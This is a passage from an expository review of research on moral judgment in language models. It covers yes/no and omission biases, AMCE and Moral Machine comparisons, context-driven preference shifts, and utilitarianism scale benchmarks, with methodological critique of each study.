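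Chat training could plausibly have this effect because the people who rate a model's replies usually judge each one separately. A "no" to a risky proposal looks prudent, and a rater who never sees the reworded question cannot notice that the model would have answered "no" to that as well. Maier told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases and that developers should use methods from cognitive psychology to test for inconsistent answers.

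Cheung and colleagues claim only some evidence that fine-tuning is the source of the two biases. Chat fine-tuning combines example conversations, human ratings and safety training, and their comparison does not show which of these is responsible. It covers one family of models, and the developers of the other three models in the first study have not released versions with only pretraining. A pretrained model that answered almost at random would also show neither bias, so the absence of bias does not show that its judgments were consistent.

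A larger study from 2026 makes the general idea more plausible. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that chat models matched people's behavior in experiments less well than pretrained models did, and that Centaur matched it much better, even on new tasks. The study looked at overall resemblance to people, so it does not show where these two biases come from.

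Not all chat models prefer inaction or answering "no". DeepSeek-R1's *I* of 0.21 indicates a general preference for acting or for answering "yes", which Wu and Deng's questions do not separate. R1 was also fine-tuned, so if fine-tuning causes the biases, their strength and even their direction must depend on how the developer does it.

### Tests of other and newer models

Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely will do so only if the driver agrees. In the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Answering "no" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, so a model that answers "no" to both accepts the default outcome each time.

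| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% |

The larger model in each family answered "no" to both less often. The rate was 49% for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 11% for the larger one. Both had chat fine-tuning from the same developer, so such training does not produce a fixed amount of bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned toward "yes" instead.

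Lee and colleagues call their measure omission bias, but not acting always means answering "no" in their scenarios, so a model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score as one biased against intervening. They also tested no people. And they deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only scenarios on which a language model reached opposite conclusions when told to apply five moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. On average, the eight models answered "no" to both versions in about 30% of the chosen scenarios and about 12% of the rejected ones. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often the problem arises in ordinary use.

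In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested the "no" bias more carefully on ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The test used 20 dilemmas, nearly all copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. For three of the models, Huang also paired the original questions with reworded ones, some from the earlier study and some newly written in the same style. The table shows how often these three models answered "no" to both questions in a pair with reasoning off, for each way the prompt listed the permitted answers. The percentages are calculated from the net bias and consistency rates that Huang reports.

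| Model | "Answer only with yes or no" | Same prompt, with "no" listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 41% |

A respondent who answered two questions by flipping a coin would say "no" to both 25% of the time. Some models released after the original study still show the bias toward "no". Much of Haiku's apparent preference for "no" was a preference for whichever answer came last in the prompt, while Sonnet's was mostly a preference for the word itself.

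A model that passes one rewording test can evidently fail another. In another test, Huang changed one word, from "Do you approve" to "Do you oppose". GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased, answering "no" to both only 8 points more often than "yes" to both. But when the letters A and B stood for "yes" and "no", the model showed a 42-point bias toward one of the two verdicts, whichever letter expressed it. When Huang rewrote the whole question, that bias shrank to between 7 and 13 points, too little to rule out chance, but a 29-point bias toward the word "no" appeared.

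Switching reasoning on reduced the bias in some models. In the approve/oppose test, it cut the excess of "no" answers by 70 points for Sonnet 4.5 and by 31 points for Haiku 4.5. It barely changed Luna's small excess. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning but leaned toward "yes" by up to 19 points with it.

Huang also asked the models to rate each course of action on numerical scales. The bias toward a particular answer was strongest on dilemmas where these ratings were nearly even, and it almost disappeared where a model clearly favored one side. A set of easy dilemmas can therefore make a biased model look consistent. When the models wrote in their own words what they would do, 97.5% of the replies contained a clear choice, and the choices agreed closely with the ratings (a median correlation of .87). So the models usually had a preference, and the yes/no format distorted their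 answers.

Huang's scores measure models' preference for particular answers, not for inaction. They show that the "no" bias persists in some newer models and is weak or absent in others, but not whether omission bias has also changed.

Lee and colleagues found that models answered "no" to both versions less often, on average, if they first reasoned step by step or stated a general moral principle. Asking a model for a tentative answer and then for the best argument against it had the opposite effect, perhaps because an early "no" influenced the reasoning that followed. The first two prompts also made models answer "yes" to both versions more often, so part of the improvement came from replacing one bias with another.

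### Whether an adviser should favor inaction

A preference for inaction is not always a mistake. Dentella and colleagues argue that a bias can be useful and that removing it does not necessarily improve decisions. A chat model usually gets only one side of a story and cannot check the facts. If it advises against confronting a friend or reporting a colleague, the user can often still do so later, but cannot undo a confrontation. Many moral theories also hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and under these theories some cases of omission bias are not errors.

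This defense is strongest when waiting keeps options open. It is weaker in a case Lee and colleagues describe, in which a model advises a patient to go ahead with surgery that is already scheduled but not to schedule the same surgery if it isn't, even though the patient's condition, risks and benefits are the same. In a real hospital, the booking could itself be evidence for the surgery, since a doctor presumably had a reason to make it. That reasoning doesn't apply if the scenario states that the medical facts are the same and no doctor has yet formed a view.

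Caution cannot justify the "no" bias, because a cautious adviser favors one course over another and recommends it however the user phrases the question. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you leave the meeting?" and "Do you stay in the meeting?" tells one user to stay and another, in the same situation, to leave. Neutrality, the best excuse for the bias, doesn't justify these answers either, because a person must either leave the meeting or stay in it. It can justify answering "no" to both approving and opposing a decision, since a person can do neither.

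## Measuring sensitivity by changing one feature of a scenario

A model's tendency to answer "no" biases the results less when researchers compare its answers to two versions of a scenario. If the tendency lowers the rate of "yes" equally in both versions, subtracting one rate from the other cancels its effect. This doesn't work for a model that answers "no" to everything, because its answers are the same in both versions.

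### The average marginal component effect

Scenarios usually vary in more than one feature. In 2014 Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto proposed a way to separate the features in surveys where people choose between options that differ in many ways at once. Their measure, the average marginal component effect (AMCE), is the change in the probability of a choice when one feature changes, averaged over all combinations *x* of the other features:

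AMCE = (1 / |*X*|) Σ [*p*(choice | feature present, *x*) − *p*(choice | feature absent, *x*)], summed over all *x* in *X*

The table applies the formula to invented rates of accepting a sacrifice:

| Scenario | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Lever, saves five | 80% | 95% |
| Lever, saves two | 70% | 65% |
| Push, saves five | 50% | 35% |
| Push, saves two | 20% | 25% |
| *Effect of saving five instead of two* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
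| *Effect of pushing instead of using the lever* | −0.40 | −0.50 |

Among the people, saving five instead of two raises acceptance by 10 points with the lever and by 30 points with the push. The AMCE is the average of the two, 20 points or 0.20. The model has the same AMCE, although the number of lives affects its answers mainly in the lever cases. The AMCE also depends on the mix of scenarios. If three-quarters of them had involved the lever, the same answers would have given 0.15 for the people and 0.25 for the model, and the model would have looked more sensitive to outcomes.

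The *C* and *N* scores of the CAN algorithm are effects of this kind, with benefits and norms as the two features.

AMCEs for people and models can be compared directly because they are calculated only from rates of choice. For people the rate is the share of respondents who choose an answer, and for a model it is the share of replies or the probability of the answer. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same formula for both. They collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people to each of 62 moral stories and gave the same stories to models. Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared people's greater reluctance to accept harm that requires personal force, and no model clearly shared people's greater tolerance of harm as a side effect. These effects are less certain than they would be in a randomized design, because the stories came from four earlier papers and those that differ in personal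 force may also differ in other ways.

### Choosing who survives a crash

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) calculated AMCEs for 52 models from 2023 and 2024 and compared them with the human AMCEs from the original Moral Machine experiment. Each model answered between 5,000 and 50,000 scenarios in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. The scenarios varied nine features, three of which are relevant here. The number of lives concerns outcomes, lawfulness (whether pedestrians are crossing legally) concerns norms, and intervention (whether the car must swerve to spare a group) concerns inaction.

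A respondent who spares the larger group with probability *p* spares the smaller one with probability 1 − *p*, so the AMCE for number is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. An AMCE of 0.6 therefore means that the respondent spares the larger group 80% of the time, not 60%.

| Respondents | Number of lives | Larger group spared | Lawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 to 0.7 | 80% to 85% | 0.3 to 0.4 |
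| GPT-4 | above 0.9 | above 95% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 | 85% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 0.8 | above 90% | 0.7 |
| Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) | −0.4 | 30% | about 0 |

*The human values are ranges because the paper rounds them differently in different passages.*

Ahmad and Takemoto conclude that the models have a strong utilitarian bias, but the results in the lawfulness column don't fit that description. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reacted more strongly than people to both the number of lives and lawfulness. GPT-4o matched people on the number of lives but reacted about twice as strongly to lawfulness. These models seem generally more decisive than people, rather than specifically more utilitarian. Some of the difference may also come from comparing a single, consistent model with a group of people who disagree with each other.

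The negative values for the two small Gemma models more likely reflect a preference for one of the labels than a preference for letting more people die, because Ahmad and Takemoto used the "Case 1" and "Case 2" prompts that Oh and Demberg had criticized.

The intervention effect is closely related to the *A* score of the CAN algorithm. If a respondent swerves in a share *A* of the scenarios, their intervention effect is (1 − *A*) − *A*, or 1 − 2*A*. A positive value therefore indicates a preference for staying on course. Ahmad and Takemoto plot this effect for every model but draw no conclusions about it.

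#### Distance from human preferences

To summarize how closely a model resembles people, Ahmad and Takemoto use the Euclidean distance between the model's nine effects, *m*ⱼ, and the human ones, *h*ⱼ:

*d* = √[Σⱼ (*m*ⱼ − *h*ⱼ)²]

A distance of zero means identical effects. GPT-4 came closest to people, at 0.6 to 0.8 depending on the version, and the small Gemma 2 models were farthest, at about 2.0.

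The distance is not very informative about outcomes and norms because it gives all nine features equal weight. For GPT-4, Ahmad and Takemoto mention rounded differences on six of the features. The squares of these differences add up to 0.61, which gives a distance of about 0.78. Lawfulness and the number of lives together account for only about 30% of the sum of squares. The largest contribution comes from GPT-4's preference for pedestrians over passengers.

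The distance can also stay nearly the same when the effect of one feature changes greatly. In GPT-3.5, the lawfulness effect fell from 0.7 in the March 2023 version to about zero in later versions, while the distance stayed between 0.7 and 0.9.

Larger open models tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −.54 between size and distance). The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones, but open models with more than 10 billion parameters also had a median of 0.9. Larger models were not always closer, however. The distance was 1.2 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and 1.5 for the 3-billion-parameter version.

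Newer versions were not consistently closer to people. Claude Sonnet's distance fell from 1.2 to 0.9 between versions 3 and 3.5, while the distance for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 between versions 3 and 3.1. If small models choose partly by an option's label, some of the link between size and distance may reflect how well they handle the format rather than their moral judgments.

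#### What a forced choice leaves out

In the crash scenarios, the car hits somebody whichever option the respondent chooses, so the answers cannot show whether the respondent considers either option permissible. They also cannot show whether the respondent would harm an otherwise safe person to save others, unless the analysis isolates the cases where the car must swerve. For example, someone who would never push a man off a footbridge can still prefer that a car hit one person instead of five.

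A respondent can have a large AMCE for a feature that matters only slightly to them. Suppose one respondent thinks it slightly better to spare lawful pedestrians and another thinks it far better. If both always act on that preference, they get the same score. Making them weigh lawfulness against the number of lives, for example by choosing between one lawful pedestrian and three unlawful ones, would help to distinguish them.

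Lawfulness is also an imperfect stand-in for norm sensitivity. It describes the behavior of the potential victims, whereas *N* in the CNI model concerns norms that apply to the respondent's own act. A high value for lawfulness may therefore reflect a view about who deserves protection.

### Adding a reason to break the rule

Sauter and Schirmer changed one feature at a time in scenarios where the respondent must decide whether to break a moral rule. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 base scenarios adapted from those of Scherrer and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each, which the researchers reviewed by hand. In the hostage dilemma, the variations are:

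- **Consequences:** killing the gang's leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- **Emotion:** a recording carries the hostages' terrified screams and pleas for help.
- **Relationship:** the hostages are the respondent's own family.

The contextual preference shift (CPS) is the resulting change in the probability of breaking the rule:

CPS = *p*(breaking the rule | variation) − *p*(breaking the rule | base scenario)

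For models, each probability is a marginal action likelihood, which is averaged over the six forms of the question. The AMCE of the variation is the average CPS over all scenarios.

All 22 models moved toward breaking the rule on average, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table gives the averages for four developers' models on the 108 scenarios that have all three variations, along with the human survey results.

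| Respondents | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (20 scenarios) | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| OpenAI models | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.067 |
| Anthropic models | 0.077 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) models | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek models | 0.095 | 0.069 | 0.072 |

On average, the models were most sensitive to consequences, while people were most sensitive to relationships. Individual models varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to emotion and relationships than to consequences. When the prompt stated consequences, GPT-5.1's judgments moved only about 5 points without reasoning and 6 with it, while Qwen3-8B's moved 17.5 points without reasoning and 11.6 with it.

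Models that usually kept the rule in the base scenarios shifted about as much as those that often broke it. A model that rarely breaks the rule in the base scenarios may therefore still break it more often when a scenario adds reasons to do so.

These shifts are not comparable with the *C* scores of the CNI dilemmas, because *C* measures how responses change when the balance of harms and benefits reverses. The consequence variation mostly states a benefit the reader could already infer, though it sometimes adds a new one, as with the gang's further crimes. The CPS also does not distinguish a respondent who weighs outcomes from one who accepts any argument for an option. A variation describing the harm of breaking the rule would help distinguish them, because it should move the first respondent back toward the rule.

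Some changes to a scenario affected people's judgments but had little or no effect on those of models. Emphasizing a patient's agony made people more willing to assist in a death but did not shift most models' judgments. When a military order to stand down put civilians at risk, all three variations produced large shifts in people and almost none in models. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that safety training explains the difference on assisted death and that training to follow instructions explains the difference on the military order.

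### How much the human survey can support

The survey had 132 unpaid participants, of whom 71% were under 35 and 86% had a European cultural background. Each person saw one version of each of the 20 scenarios. All three shifts were reliably above zero, but their order by size is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap substantially. The intervals run from 0.04 to 0.13 for consequences, 0.04 to 0.18 for emotion and 0.05 to 0.19 for relationships.

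The 20 scenarios also cover only four moral rules, including "do not kill" and "do not break the law", but this doesn't seem to explain why the models reacted most to consequences. In the published results for those four rules, the models' average shifts are about 0.095 for consequences, 0.074 for emotion and 0.058 for relationships. The instruction to answer from gut feeling is a more serious concern because, as Sauter and Schirmer note, weighing consequences may take more deliberate thought. People with time to reflect might have reacted more strongly to consequences.

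#### Agreement on the answer and on the change

The study's main result is that a model can agree with people on the base scenarios but not change its answers where people change theirs. To measure base agreement, Sauter and Schirmer sorted each scenario by whether the answers favored breaking the rule, favored keeping it, or were split nearly evenly. They then calculated rank correlations between the shifts in human and model answers across the 20 scenarios. A high correlation means that the model's answers shifted most in the scenarios where people's did.

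| Model | Base agreement | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | .40 | .50 | .28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | −.12 | .15 | .28 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | .52 | .61 | .18 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35% | .17 | −.01 | −.24 |

GPT-4.1 agreed with people more often than OpenHermes did, but its shifts in judgment correlated less with people's shifts for consequences and emotion. OpenHermes and Mistral 7B Instruct share the same pretrained model and base agreement with people, so their different correlations suggest that fine-tuning affects which scenarios change a model's judgments.

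Models with higher base agreement also tended to shift more like people, with exceptions such as OpenHermes. Across the 22 models, base agreement has a correlation of about .6 with the average of each model's three correlations. Part of this link may be a ceiling effect, because a person or model that already breaks the rule in nearly every case has little room to break it more often.

The low correlations may also be due more to the survey's small size than to the models. If the four versions were evenly distributed, about 33 people saw each version of a scenario. With so few answers, the human shift for a single scenario has a standard error of about 12 points. The published effect sizes imply that the human shifts had a standard deviation across scenarios of about 11 points for consequences, 15 for emotion and 16 for relationships. The variation for consequences is therefore no larger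 than chance would produce, and even a model that responded exactly as people do could get a correlation near zero. The survey supports the claim that added context shifts people's judgments, but it is too small to show which scenarios shift them most.

### When stated consequences change few decisions

In other studies, models seem much less responsive. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models 100 everyday dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. In one, a teacher has seen a friend and colleague bullying students. If the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the teacher loses their job, but reporting it ends the friendship.

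Most models made the same choice in 73% to 97% of the dilemmas whether or not the prompt stated the consequences. The figure was 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 87% for GPT-4o and 91% for Grok 4.1. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions depend mostly on the dilemma itself.

This result is compatible with Sauter and Schirmer's finding, although the two sound like opposites. Claude changed its decision in 16% of the dilemmas, but that share does not show the direction of the changes. If all of them had gone in one direction, the net shift would be 0.16, larger than most shifts in Contextual MoralChoice, whereas if half had gone each way, it would be zero.

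The studies also added different kinds of text. Shafiei and colleagues described the drawbacks of both options, while Sauter and Schirmer stated only the benefits of breaking the rule. Describing drawbacks on both sides should produce a smaller net shift in judgment, even in a respondent who cares a great deal about outcomes.

Another difference is that Shafiei and colleagues used a temperature of zero, at which a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Suppose that stating the consequences raises the probability of breaking a rule from 20% to 35%. Repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would show an increase of 15 percentage points, but the answer at temperature zero would stay the same.

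Shafiei and colleagues also had three people decide each dilemma before and after reading the consequences. Any two of them chose the same option in only about two-thirds of the dilemmas. Three people are too few to show whether people would have changed their minds more often than the models did.

MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarizes a stronger negative result from 2024. Yuan and colleagues gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas that set one defensible value against another, such as truth against loyalty. The models' preferences stayed rigid when the prompt specified negative consequences, and larger models were more rigid. However, the most advanced models gave the same answer to different wordings of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time, so the rigidity applied more to their overall preferences than to individual decisions.

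#### Changing what is at stake

Wu, Ren and colleagues changed the outcomes themselves in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, instead of adding a description of them. In one scenario, a doctor faces ten waiting patients, and the first in line is never the most seriously ill. The symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. Respondents rated two options from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable).

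| Respondents | Treat the first in line: low stakes | High stakes | Treat someone else first: low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |

With higher stakes, both people and GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) became more favorable toward breaking the rule of first come, first served. GPT-4 still rated following the rule well above breaking it, whereas people's preference reversed. A forced choice between the two might therefore not have shown GPT-4's change. Mixtral's ratings did not change reliably, but they already strongly favored treating someone else first. GPT-3.5 showed no reliable change, though it gave usable ratings for at most a third of these questions.

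In a second scenario, a stranger offers a man money to paint his neighbors' front doors blue. Raising the offer from $50,000 to $5 million increased Mixtral's rating of accepting it from 3.5 to 5.1, a larger change than people's (4.4 to 5.3). A model that seems insensitive to stakes in one scenario can therefore be highly sensitive to them in another.

#### Design or model generation

Newer models are not consistently more or less sensitive than older ones. In Contextual MoralChoice, sensitivity rose in newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek but fell in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shafiei and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, kept 87% of its decisions when the prompt stated consequences, about the same as the much newer DeepSeek V3.2 (88%).

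Even a single model's measured sensitivity can depend on the study's design. Llama 3 8B showed little sensitivity to consequences on the CNI dilemmas in Wu and Deng's study (*C* = 0.05), but it moved toward breaking the rule when Sauter and Schirmer stated the benefits of doing so. The two studies used different dilemmas and prompts, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. To find out, researchers could give the same models and people one set of scenarios in four versions: with no stated consequences, with benefits of breaking the rule, with harms of breaking it, and with both.

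## How readily models and people accept harm for the greater good

A change score, such as an AMCE or a *C* score, shows how strongly respondents react to a feature of a scenario but not how often they accept a sacrifice. Someone who accepts 10% of sacrifices that save two lives and 30% of those that save five has the same change score as someone who accepts 70% and 90%. When people call a chat model utilitarian, they usually mean that it accepts sacrifices often. A model's acceptance rate depends partly on how researchers count refusals and evasions.

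### One acceptance rate, three ways of counting

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked two OpenAI models from 2024 about the switch and footbridge dilemmas, 1,000 times per model and dilemma. GPT-4o answers directly, whereas OpenAI trained o1-mini to reason before answering. The researchers named the dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and required a yes or no and the number of people who would die. They used the number to check that the model had understood the dilemma.

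| Model and dilemma | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Evasive replies discuss how hard the dilemma is without choosing, while refusals don't engage with it at all.

The model o1-mini endorsed pushing the man in 40% of all its replies. Excluding refusals raises the rate to 60% (40.1 / 66.9), and excluding evasive replies as well raises it to 67% (40.1 / 59.5).

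The 40% figure describes what a user who typed this prompt would have received. Even 67% may understate the model's leaning, because Pfeffer and colleagues attribute the refusals to restrictions on violent content, and these could easily block more replies that endorse killing someone than replies that reject it.

The study used one prompt per dilemma and collected no new human answers. Pfeffer and colleagues say GPT-4o's mixed answers to the switch case resemble those in surveys of people, but the resemblance depends on the survey. In the website study by Awad and colleagues, 81% of people accepted using the switch and 51% accepted the push. Those figures are closer to o1-mini's 99% and 40% than to GPT-4o's 42% and 0%. By that comparison, the "utilitarian turn" described by Pfeffer and colleagues brought the models' answers nearer to people's, although the website visitors answered a differently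 worded question.

### The same dilemmas put to people

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* compares ChatGPT-4's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 12 scenarios with those that 1,675 Iranian bilinguals gave in earlier studies, some in Persian and others in English or Arabic as a foreign language. Both models refused to push the man off the footbridge. Among the people, 37% of those who read the dilemma in Persian would push him, compared with 35% in English and 50% in Arabic. In a version that offered the push, the switch and doing nothing, both models chose the switch. Among the people, 27% chose the push, 34% the switch and 39% doing nothing.

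The models were more willing to accept sacrifices in some medical scenarios. In one, a hospital director can take their own son off a ventilator to save five COVID-19 patients. Both models accepted this, as did 55.5% of people. The scenario has the four versions that the CNI model requires, and ChatGPT-4 chose the better outcome in all of them, which would give it a *C* of 1 and an *N* of 0 under the CAN algorithm. Claude did so in all but one, where it refused to move the son to a better hospital because nurses might catch an infection that would not kill them. When the infection would kill the nurses, both models refused the transfer, but 47% of people still approved it. One scenario is far too little for a reliable profile, but it shows that a model can refuse to push a man off a bridge and still decide by outcomes in other cases.

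The models' judgments seem to depend on how the harm comes about. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT-4 and Claude rated taking a comatose patient's organs to save five others 1 and 2. They rated moving five injured patients into intensive care, which would result in an elderly woman's death, 4 and 5. People disagreed widely about taking the organs, with 24% choosing 1 and 18% choosing 7.

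A model's answer may also depend on the options it is given. In a yes-or-no question, ChatGPT-4 accepted taking the director's son off the ventilator, but it rated doing the same to a young stranger only 2. The rating task also offered a less direct option, reducing the stranger's oxygen supply, which ChatGPT-4 rated 4.

When a model declined to choose, the researchers asked again until it picked an option, so the results contain no refusals. They classified "no" as the deontological answer to three everyday questions: whether to keep the money in a lost wallet, lie on a résumé, or meet a judge socially to win a case. Both models answered "no" to all three. But utilitarianism doesn't recommend "yes" either, because these acts mainly benefit the person who does them, often at someone else's expense. These answers are therefore weak evidence against a utilitarian tendency.

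Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, reach the opposite conclusion, that OpenAI's models are substantially more utilitarian than people. They gave 41 dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o3-mini to test whether such models could assist judges. Across all three models, 64% of replies favored intervening, compared with an average of 52% among people.

The human figures are a weak basis for this conclusion. Some come from an online game of absurd trolley problems, and others from small experiments that John Mikhail published in 2002. The human rate of 0% for the footbridge dilemma comes from only two people.

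Intervening is also not always the utilitarian response. In one dilemma, pulling the lever saves the respondent's best friend and kills five strangers. In another, it only makes the trolley go faster. A respondent who pulled the lever in every dilemma, including these two, would get the highest possible score.

GPT-4 almost always chose to cut up a healthy hospital patient to save five others, which only 6 of 19 people accepted, yet it chose to push the man off the footbridge in only about 6% of replies. The wording may explain this odd difference. To give all the scenarios the same format, Engel and colleagues added a closing sentence to some of them. In the hospital scenario, that sentence described the choice as pulling a lever to save five patients and did not mention killing the healthy one.

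In an older comparison, *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found that two early models in the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003, were no more utilitarian than people. They gave 60 scenarios compiled by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues to both models and 30 people. In personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case, davinci-003 was less utilitarian than the people.

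Garcia and colleagues then showed the answers and their justifications to other participants, without naming the source. In personal dilemmas, these participants agreed more with the models' answers than with those written by people. But they agreed less with answers they believed a model had written, whether or not one had. They were also more likely to disagree with answers that used words such as "lives" and "save", possibly because they expected an AI to weigh harms against benefits.

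The three comparisons used different models and different mixtures of dilemmas. Almost any respondent will look more utilitarian on a set with many dilemmas about pulling a lever than on a set with many about pushing someone, so an average over dilemmas is informative only when the models and people answered the same dilemmas in the same words.

### Telling a model which theory to follow

Engel and colleagues also tested how easily an instruction changes the acceptance rate. One instruction described human dignity as an absolute limit that rules out weighing lives against each other. Another allowed dignity to be balanced against other considerations, including the number of lives saved. A third told the model to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often two of the models intervened.

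| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70% | 13% |
| Dignity can be balanced | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-3.5 refused to decide in 69% of replies when told to treat dignity as absolute and in 80% when told dignity could be balanced, but in only 5% when told to save lives.

A few sentences about dignity lowered o3-mini's rate of accepting harm for the greater good by 62 percentage points, about five times the reported gap between models and people. A company that builds a product on such a model can add similar instructions to the system prompt, so the product's acceptance rate may differ from the rate measured without them.

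The instructions changed GPT-4's answers only slightly on average, but they changed them a lot in the footbridge case. With no instruction, GPT-4 chose to push the man in about 6% of replies and gave no decision in half. It never pushed him when told to treat dignity as absolute, pushed him in 80% of replies when told to save as many lives as possible, and always pushed him when told to balance. The stronger effect of the balancing instruction is odd, since a utilitarian has no reason not to push. GPT-3.5 never pushed the man when told to save as many lives as possible, which is even odder. The instructions evidently did not move the models along a single scale from deontological to utilitarian.

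### Two kinds of utilitarian tendency

Utilitarianism permits harm for the greater good and requires people to make sacrifices for strangers. Sacrificial dilemmas test only whether people accept the harm. Kahane, Everett and colleagues designed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure agreement with both parts, and published it in 2018 in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

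The impartial beneficence subscale consists of five statements. Three are that a person must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone's life, should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, and should care about everyone's well-being equally, without favoring family or friends. The other two are that failing to help is as wrong as doing harm, and that keeping money one doesn't need is wrong if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere.

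The remaining four statements form the instrumental harm subscale. Agreeing with them means accepting harm to an innocent person when this is necessary to help several others, torture of an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds, a short period of political oppression if nothing else will secure the general welfare, and innocent deaths as collateral damage when more people survive overall.

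*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* explains that researchers can combine all nine ratings or report the subscales separately. *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, a validation of the French version, gives human averages of 4.10 for impartial beneficence (five items) and 3.19 for instrumental harm (four items). The average across all nine items is therefore 3.70.

#### The Greatest Good Benchmark

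*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) applied the scale to Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgments. The study turned each statement into two opposite scenarios, such as sacrificing one's leg to save a life and choosing not to, and compared Delphi's verdicts on the two.

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the statements to 15 chat models from 2023 and 2024. The models had to reason about each statement before rating it. Because the answer format can influence a rating, the team wrote six versions of the instructions. Two list the possible answers only in words, in opposite orders. The other four use numbers, and in two of these a 7 means "strongly disagree", so a model that always answered "7" would average 4, the neutral point, across the numbered versions. Each model answered every version ten times at a temperature of 0.5, giving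 540 replies per model.

The table shows some of the results. The last column is calculated from the other two, weighted by the number of statements.

| Respondents | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm | All nine statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.65 | 3.31 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.78 | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | 2.12 | 3.40 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 | 3.97 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 | 2.93 |
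| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 | 3.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 | 2.43 |

A single utilitarian score would be misleading because it combines support for helping strangers with acceptance of harm. Claude 3 Haiku's combined score almost matches people's, but it favored more help for strangers than people did and was much more opposed to harming anyone. Gemini 1.0 Pro would count as more utilitarian than people, although it rejected instrumental harm far more strongly. Its combined score would therefore suggest, probably wrongly, that it is more willing than people to sacrifice someone in the footbridge dilemma.

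Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither the general public's views nor any established moral theory. They discarded five of the 30 averages because the replies varied too much. Of the remaining averages, 10 of 14 were reliably higher than people's on impartial beneficence, and 9 of 11 were reliably lower on instrumental harm. Nine of the models had similar averages when they rated 90 new statements drafted by GPT-4 and reviewed by three experts.

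The finding about impartial beneficence does not hold for the strongest models in the study. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did not differ reliably from people on this subscale, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower than people. All four still rejected instrumental harm more than people did.

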